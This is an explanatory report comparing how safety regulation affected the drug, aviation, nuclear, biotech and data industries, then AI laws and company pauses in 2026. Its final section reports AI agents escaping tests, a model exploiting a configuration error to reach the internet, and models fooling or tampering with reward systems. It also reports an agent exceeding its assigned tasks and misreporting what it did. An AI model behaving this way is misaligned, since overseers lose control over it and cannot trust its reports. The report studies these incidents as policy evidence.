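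### Medicines: fewer new drugs, and a lead that came later

The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The new law also made them prove that it worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

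Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs containing a chemical never sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the number without the 1962 law, Peltzman used 15 years of earlier data to relate new drugs to the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. After allowing for money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He dealt with drug safety separately, so that figure excludes any injuries the law prevented.

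Fifteen observations is a small sample, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, changes in demand explain that drop, but chemists may instead have been running out of easy discoveries.

The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If American innovation would otherwise have kept pace with Britain's, this suggests the law reduced the flow of new drugs in the United States by about 54%, compared with 66% in Peltzman's model for the same years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage, because companies also abandoned drugs for Britain if they could not afford to get them approved in America.

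Defenders of the law replied that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones or would not have worked. Peltzman's finding held when he judged the drugs by expert opinion instead of sales, but this did not persuade officials. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the policy world's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

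By then doctors were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans waited longer than Europeans for new medicines. Wardell warned in *Rx* that slow approvals and declining innovation left people ill or dead who might have been well. The law also pushed some production out of the country, because American companies could not export drugs that the FDA had not approved. Companies that wanted to sell such drugs abroad had to build factories there.

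The United States nevertheless became the world's leading country for new drugs while still requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale found that about 64% of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 reached American patients first. High American prices and generous public funding for research probably helped the industry more than the FDA did, and nobody has shown how large the American lead would be without the 1962 law. The drug case supports the claim that an approval rule can slow innovation a great deal, but the United States did not permanently lose its place.

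It is less clear that the 1962 law would have stopped another thalidomide. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law by repeatedly asking for more evidence. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA might eventually have approved it, and quotes two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept it out. Kelsey's delay still protected Americans because news of the birth defects arrived from Europe while she was waiting, which suggests that a delay can be useful even when the regulator does not know what to look for.

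Delay can also kill people. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

### Aircraft: the Comet and the 737 MAX

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke apart over the Mediterranean, and Britain grounded the fleet. Government engineers put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and simulated repeated flights by raising and lowering the pressure inside until it split. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the cabin is pressurized.

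De Havilland had tested the cabin for fatigue and thought it would last for many more flights than it did. But the section the company tested had already been through a high-pressure test, which had strengthened the metal around the weak points and so made the aircraft look safer than it was.

A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, about three weeks before Pan Am's 707, but the 707 outsold it. Boeing built about 1,000 707s, including military versions, while de Havilland built just over 100 Comets. The 707 carried far more passengers, and Boeing had also benefited from an American military contract for a similar aircraft and could learn from the British investigation.

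Safety rules did not cost Britain its lead in jet airliners. A stricter rule on fatigue testing might have delayed the Comet but prevented the crashes, and nobody seems to have estimated whether Britain would have kept its lead. The Comet was small and expensive to run, so Boeing might well have overtaken it anyway. The case shows that being first is worth little if the product fails, and that a competitor can profit from the leader's accident.

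The Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence that weak oversight can be expensive. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and Boeing responded the following August with an updated 737 instead of a new design. The update included software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment, and Boeing persuaded it that pilots did not need simulator training for the new model.

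Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and Airbus delivered 800, but in 2019 Boeing delivered only 380 while Airbus delivered 863.

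To win an order from Southwest Airlines, Boeing had promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Paying that on 1,000 aircraft would have cost $1 billion, a twentieth of the cost of the grounding. Training alone might not have prevented both crashes, and a proper review of the software would have taken extra time, but only a very long delay would have cost more than the 20-month grounding. This case is evidence against the overtaking argument, because Boeing lost ground to a company whose regulators were no more lenient.

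### Nuclear power: South Korea builds for less

American companies dominated the early market for nuclear reactors, and South Korea's first reactor was an American design. In a 2016 comparison of construction costs in seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that South Korean costs had fallen by about half since the early 1970s, while American costs had risen several-fold. Nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures.

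More recent projects show a similar gap. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity, and started up about seven years late. South Korean companies led the construction of four reactors in the United Arab Emirates for an estimated $25 billion to $32 billion, or about $4,500 to $5,700 per kilowatt. The estimates differ in how they treat financing costs, so the true gap may be smaller.

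Safety rules explain some of the increase in American reactor costs. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the regulator demanded changes to plants already under construction. Crews had to redo finished work while interest on the construction loans mounted. But American costs had been rising before the accident, and utilities had already cancelled many reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

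In 2020, engineers at MIT led by Philip Eash-Gates tried to work out why reactor construction costs had risen. They attributed more than half the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Their breakdown probably understates the effect of regulation, since some of the supervisors were there to satisfy inspectors.

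Nobody has established how much of the cost gap with South Korea comes from safety rules. If they accounted for half of the difference between $16,000 and $5,000 per kilowatt, an American reactor without those rules would still cost about $10,500 per kilowatt, about twice as much as a South Korean one. South Korea also gained from building the same design repeatedly with the same suppliers. Its written standards were not especially lax, since the American regulator certified its main export design in 2019, but they were not always enforced. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and South Korea had to shut several reactors down.

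The United States lost its lead in building nuclear reactors, and frequent changes to its rules contributed. This partly supports the argument that AI safety standards would let a rival country overtake. It also suggests that a stable, demanding rule may cost a developer much less than one that changes halfway through a project.

### Genetically modified crops: Europe falls behind

Genetically modified crops support the overtaking argument best. European scientists helped invent them, and in the early 1980s a laboratory in Ghent, Belgium, was among the first to put a foreign gene into a plant. The United States then regulated the crops largely through existing laws, while Europe required special approval for anything made by genetic modification. From the late 1990s until 2004, the European Union approved almost none.

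More than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is now genetically modified. European farmers can grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it grows in Spain and Portugal. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

European shoppers and supermarkets were also hostile to these crops, so some of this would have happened under looser rules. In 2011, Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers could earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they were allowed to grow the crops wherever they were useful. European farms produce several hundred billion euros' worth of goods a year, so the loss was well below 1% of their output.

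Europe could tolerate falling behind because it could buy what it had chosen not to produce. It imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya a year for animal feed, and in 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the American pioneer of the technology, for about $63 billion.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Tegmark uses drug and aircraft rules as models for AI standards, but those rules mostly apply to products. To sell a drug or an airliner in the United States, a foreign company has to meet the same standard as an American one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that a rule does not affect competitiveness if both competitors face it. Such a rule can even protect the leader. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 without American or European certification, which kept it out of the largest foreign markets.

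A rule on releasing AI models to the public would similarly restrain Chinese companies that wanted American customers, although it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download. It would not restrain a Chinese laboratory building AGI for the army, which does not need an American regulator's permission to use it.

Pollution rules more closely resemble a rule on how companies develop AI, since they apply only to a country's own factories. The small effects economists found are therefore encouraging, but they come from industries that compete for decades. After Quebec tightened its rules, manufacturers' productivity fell in the first year, recovered slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the fourth, according to research that Ambec and colleagues describe. American AI companies lead by only about seven months, so a rival could overtake them during a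 first year like that, whereas the American drug industry had about 30 years to recover from the 1962 amendments.

Countries could also tolerate losing a lead in these industries because they could still buy from foreign firms. British airlines could buy Boeing's aircraft, and an American utility could in principle hire South Korean builders. If AGI gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, the country in second place could not count on buying AGI.

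The harms in these cases were also mostly limited, so people could learn from them. Crashes killed hundreds of people, but investigators could still recover the wreckage, find the fault and change the rules for the next aircraft. Regulators wrote much of today's aviation and drug law after accidents. They could do the same for AI after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but they could not rely on this approach for an AGI that permanently escaped control. Any standard meant to prevent that would have to work before anyone had seen the failure, which none of these industries managed with its first rules.

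## What have data and AI laws done to the industries they cover?

Software companies resemble AI developers more closely than reactor builders or farmers do, and economists have studied one software law in detail, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since it took effect on 25 May 2018, organizations have needed a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. They must also keep the data secure and let people see, correct and delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

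The GDPR is a demanding privacy law that Europe imposed on a fast-moving industry when the United States did not. People who oppose AI safety standards worry about this kind of situation, though the GDPR itself has nothing to do with losing control of AI.

### Did the GDPR drive apps off the market?

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get about a third less value from apps.

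The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so there is no unaffected group of apps to compare against. Janßen and colleagues therefore compare the market before and after the law, and anything else that changed in 2018 could distort their result.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, not much more than before. The researchers conclude that Google's purge probably explains most of the disappearances.

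The finding about new apps is better supported, because new arrivals also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge had no effect. However, the decline began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers saw the law coming, but a market running out of easy ideas would show much the same decline. They also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers are good evidence that the law had some effect, but they don't show whether it reduced new apps by anywhere near half.

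### Did investors leave?

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same period. If European deals fell from 100 a month to 80 while American deals rose from 200 to 216, Europe would be at 80% of its old level and the United States at 108%. Europe would then be down 26% relative to the United States, although its own deals fell only 20%.

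The number of monthly deals in European ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

The method works only if the two markets would otherwise have moved together. It also counts some money twice if American investors responded to the GDPR by investing at home, because that lowers the European figure and raises the American one. Double counting is less of a worry because a comparison with countries outside both regions gave similar results. The timing also suggests that the GDPR caused the fall, since most of it came after the law took effect in 2018 and little came between the law's passage in 2016 and that date. But the data stop in April 2019, and the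 effect was already weaker in the second six months than in the first.

Later research suggests that investors' distance from start-ups mattered. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. The number led by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, presumably because a local partner could judge whether a start-up was complying.

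A newer version of that paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison. It measures how much worse data-heavy industries did than other industries in Europe, then subtracts the same difference in the United States. This removes the effect of anything that hurt all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Deals with American investors and no European partner still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

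These results count against Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets. That may happen when a clear rule replaces a confusing one, but the GDPR left companies unsure what it required. Many start-ups planned to copy how the big platforms complied, and several of those platforms announced how they would comply only around the day the law took effect.

### What did compliance cost?

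*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure how much data companies stored and how much computing they did. It compared European companies with similar American ones in the same industry, leaving out multinationals because they might fall under both sets of rules. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend.

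Those are large changes, but they do not show how much the law cost. Demirer and colleagues estimated how companies combine data and computing, then calculated that the law affected companies' behaviour as much as a 22% rise in the price of data would have. Because data accounts for a small part of most companies' spending, the law raised total running costs by only about 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers. Across all the European companies in the industries studied, that came to €18.1 billion a year.

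The calculation leaves out products that companies never developed and ideas they never tried, which is the loss Janßen and colleagues were looking for. Average costs can therefore rise only slightly even when many new products are lost.

The GDPR also had benefits. Apps asked for less sensitive information afterwards, although they had started to do so before the law. Johnson (2023) reviews the research in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and finds that most of it documents harm to companies, alongside some measurable gains in privacy. Some advertisers did better with the customers who still agreed to share their data. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that the law sped up patenting in the technologies companies needed to comply, as the weak version of Porter's hypothesis predicts. Technology companies' profits still fell by 2.1%, because their costs rose while their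 sales did not change.

The evidence on the GDPR shows that a broad technology law can have costs that researchers can detect within a year. It isn't enough to show that the law was a mistake, because economists have been much better at measuring the costs to companies than at putting a value on privacy.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data to train it. The service returned at the end of the month after OpenAI made changes.

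Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block to find out what programmers lose without the chatbot. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each Italian user's activity in the four working days after the block with their activity a week earlier, then subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain.

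Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones did slightly better. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than it saved them.

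An earlier version of the research, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reached a much gloomier conclusion. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Neither version deserves great confidence, because the result changed so much with a larger sample and different measures.

Investors seem to have expected the block to do some harm. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a study that used Italian companies' share prices during the block to estimate what generative AI was worth to them. But share prices also reflect fears about the future, and in early April nobody knew the block would last only a month.

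The Italian case is a poor guide to how much harm a block would do now. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and many people bypassed the block with software that hid their location. AI agents now do whole programming tasks, so losing all of them would do far more harm than losing one unreliable chatbot did. The block also restricted the use of AI, whereas most proposed safety standards restrict how companies develop or release it.

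### Did regulation put Europe behind in AI?

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It has separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning because it has the broadest AI law of any large economy and no frontier AI developer.

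But Europe was behind before the Act became law. Stanford University's AI Index counted 61 notable AI models from American institutions in 2023, 21 from the EU and 15 from China. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so some investors may have stayed away because they expected it to pass. However, that first draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and American companies already led in building them.

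In a September 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's economic weakness partly on regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators dealing with digital networks. He also blamed a shortage of capital for growing companies, the many national barriers that remain in the single market, and electricity that cost companies two to three times as much as in the United States.

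The EU has a large shortage of venture capital. Jia and colleagues note that venture investment there has averaged 0.2% of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.

The GDPR research gives a rough idea of how much of this gap regulation might explain. If the law had permanently cut European venture investment by 26%, and repealing it brought all of that money back, investment would rise from 0.2% of GDP to about 0.27%, closing about a seventh of the gap. This calculation is crude, because the 26% refers to the number of deals and the 0.2% includes years before the law. But that share would have to be several times larger for privacy law to be the main reason Europe has less venture capital.

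European customers have also had to wait for some AI products:

| Product | First release in the United States | Release in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Google had not answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator about Bard, and the regulator asked Meta to postpone training its AI on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, which it said could force it to open its phones to other companies in ways that would weaken security. Apple had a commercial interest in resisting that law, so its explanation may be incomplete.

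The AI Act caused none of these delays, because its rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply. The delays had little effect on AI development. Google kept improving its models while European users waited for Bard.

Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Developers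 don't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so these are disclosure and testing rules in the terms used earlier.

Most of the Act's heavier duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also bans using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children, starting in December 2026.

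Nobody can yet say how much the AI Act has cost Europe, partly because companies have not had to obey much of it. Some companies clearly expect it to be expensive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the main duties for two years. Businesses often overstate the cost of rules they oppose, but a law can also change their plans before it applies.

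The AI Act's effect is also hard to measure because the Act treats foreign and European developers alike when they sell in Europe. Comparing OpenAI with Mistral wouldn't isolate that effect, since both are under the same law and OpenAI has far more money, cheaper electricity and a larger home market. Comparing countries is not much easier. Japan has regulated AI very lightly and, like Europe, has no developer at the frontier, which suggests that light regulation is not enough to produce one but doesn't show that the AI Act is harmless.

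### China regulated early and stayed close

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government review before offering generative AI to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* cover any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes every major chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chinese developers have stayed only months behind the most advanced American models, even though the rule as written is close to an approval requirement.

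The rules sometimes cause delays. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until the end of August, more than five months later. The delay hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because ChatGPT was not available in China and Baidu's domestic competitors had to wait too.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 sets out the regulator's requirements. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the government to discrimination and breach of copyright. It then checks its model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless ones, including some about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by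 making its model refuse everything sensitive.

Enforcement has varied widely. The first draft of the rules, in April 2023, would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer could do. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy. About 64 services had registered by the end of 2023, and another 238 registered in 2024. Companies that build a product on another company's registered model follow a simpler local procedure. In 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI and removed more than 3,500 products, many of which had never registered.

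The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that China's government has gone easy on AI companies because it wants the industry to grow. If she is right, a country can have strict rules on paper and still impose little burden on companies.

China's experience shows that a large AI industry can live with a mandatory review before release. It is much weaker evidence that the industry could live with Tegmark's standard, because controlling what a chatbot says is a far easier task than proving that a powerful system is safe:

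- The regulator can list the forbidden subjects, so the company knows what to test. Nobody has a similar list of the ways in which an AGI might escape control.
- A test that tolerates one bad answer in ten is useless when a single failure could be irreversible.
- A company can add much of the control late, through extra training or a filter that blocks certain words. If a chatbot says something forbidden anyway, the company can delete the answer and adjust the filter.
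- The rules exempt AI that the public cannot use, so a developer can train a more powerful model and use it for research before anyone reviews it.

Without the rules, Chinese developers might have been even closer to the frontier. This is hard to test because there is no comparable country without the rules, and the shortage of advanced chips probably hides any smaller effect they had. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the American ban on those chips. He did not mention censorship, though a Chinese executive would have good reasons not to.

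### Have the American state laws had any effect?

No study seems to have measured how California's SB 53 has affected investment, where companies locate, or when they release models. The law has applied only since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

More time may not make SB 53's effects much easier to measure. The GDPR research used data on millions of apps and thousands of investment deals, whereas SB 53's heaviest duties apply to a handful of companies that each release a few major models a year. The law covers all the leading American developers, so economists have no similar group outside it for comparison. A researcher who looked only at release dates could also easily blame California's law for the delays that federal officials requested in 2026.

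There is no sign that AI laws have had a large effect on where companies locate. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Moving would also do little to help a company avoid these laws. New York's, for example, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a company that left would also have to give up its customers there to escape the law.

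Threats to leave are poor evidence too. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might withdraw from Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices.

Investors have kept putting enormous sums into California's AI companies since the law took effect, so it cannot have frightened many of them away. But investment is changing too much for a loss of 1% or 2% to be noticeable, and Alexander estimates that such rules cost no more than that.

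### Small firms or frontier developers?

The costs researchers have measured fall mainly on small companies. In earlier estimates described by VoxEU, Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR had no significant effect on the profits or sales of large technology companies such as Apple and Google, but that small information technology companies lost twice as much profit as the average firm. Demirer and colleagues also found that the cost of data rose less for larger companies.

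Size matters because much of the compliance work is the same for every company. A data protection officer who costs €100,000 a year takes up 10% of revenue at a company that earns €1 million and 0.0001% at one that earns €100 billion. A large company needs more than one officer, but the number doesn't grow in proportion to its revenue. Small companies also depend on outside investors, who dislike uncertainty about whether a product is legal.

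Demirer and colleagues found smaller cost increases for companies that do a lot of computing relative to the data they store. AI developers fit that description well, but the study's cloud records end in 2021, before the dispute over using personal data to train chatbots.

The clearest burden on the largest developers so far has been delay in entering a single market. Privacy law delayed Bard by four months and Meta AI by about a year and a half. Researchers have not yet measured a burden from disclosure and testing rules for frontier models, but these rules are so new, and cover so few companies, that researchers would probably have missed a moderate one.

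The GDPR applies to more than 20 million companies, while California's and the EU's rules for the most powerful models use thresholds of computing power to exclude nearly everyone. Rules this narrow should avoid most of the harm that economists found from the GDPR. But as training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. Legislators will then have to leave some dangerous models outside the rules or lower the thresholds, and lower thresholds would bring in the smaller companies that have suffered most from past technology laws.

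## Do governments and companies hold back out of self-interest?

Laws would matter less if developers and governments restrained themselves. According to the builder-risk argument, they will do so without a treaty once they see that a system might escape their control. AI agents escaped from tests at several companies in 2026, so we can compare that prediction with what the companies and the two governments did afterwards.

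### What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop?

Both companies paused some of their testing and some of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused twice and then dropped a planned release.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What carried on or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Other research and work on customer products |
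| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
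| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Work on the underlying model |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored them one at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of runs involving its new model, Astra, still had to be moved to more secure systems.

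OpenAI says the changes caused "great cost and delays" but gives no total. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it runs this way, it would lose less than a month of lead, based on the earlier estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September the company had restarted its largest training run and planned to release Astra soon, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

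OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's systems and found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses total 25 days, about an eighth of a seven-month American lead.

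Anthropic and OpenAI differed less in their behaviour than in their public statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But 12 days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

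### Self-interest or outside pressure?

The best evidence of self-interest comes from the spring, before either company had a public scandal. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its reward system. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

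Anthropic had ordinary business reasons to take these precautions. It thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and a model that cheats in training is a worse product. To see how much worse, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's own account is the only source for both the precautions and the experiment.

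OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also made business sense. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its assigned tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. Few customers would want an agent like that, even if they didn't fear an AI takeover. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.

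Outside pressure also played a part. OpenAI's first pause followed an attack it had learned about from the victim. By September, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing companies to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason both to look careful and to keep releasing models.

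OpenAI seems to have paused development before telling the public that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, which suggests it was not simply reacting to bad publicity. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company halted development hours after disclosing the behavior on 25 September. But if the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, it began around 20 September.

These pauses show that a company will stop part of its work without a law or a matching promise from competitors. But both companies expected to repair the faults and carry on. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to give up a very valuable model they could not make safe, which is the decision Tegmark worries about.

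### The White House accord

The American government has also relied on voluntary restraint. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called it morally binding, but no court or regulator can enforce it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

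Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

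If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors at least a year before Illinois law requires them. One stated purpose of the controls is to prevent models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which was a real problem in 2026. But the published commitments don't limit how powerful a model a company may train, and the White House has announced no penalty for falling short.

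In November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). That is softer than calling the danger a hoax, but it still leaves him free to reject any rule that would seriously reduce the value of American AI companies, as a pause probably would.

### Does China see the danger?

China's government now officially recognizes loss of control as a risk. In September it published a policy document, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the government warns in it that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

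Chinese companies have begun to publish more about safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent released an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including independent tests for severe risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organization to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke calls this a welcome change, citing an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them.

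Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to produce the risks that worry American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

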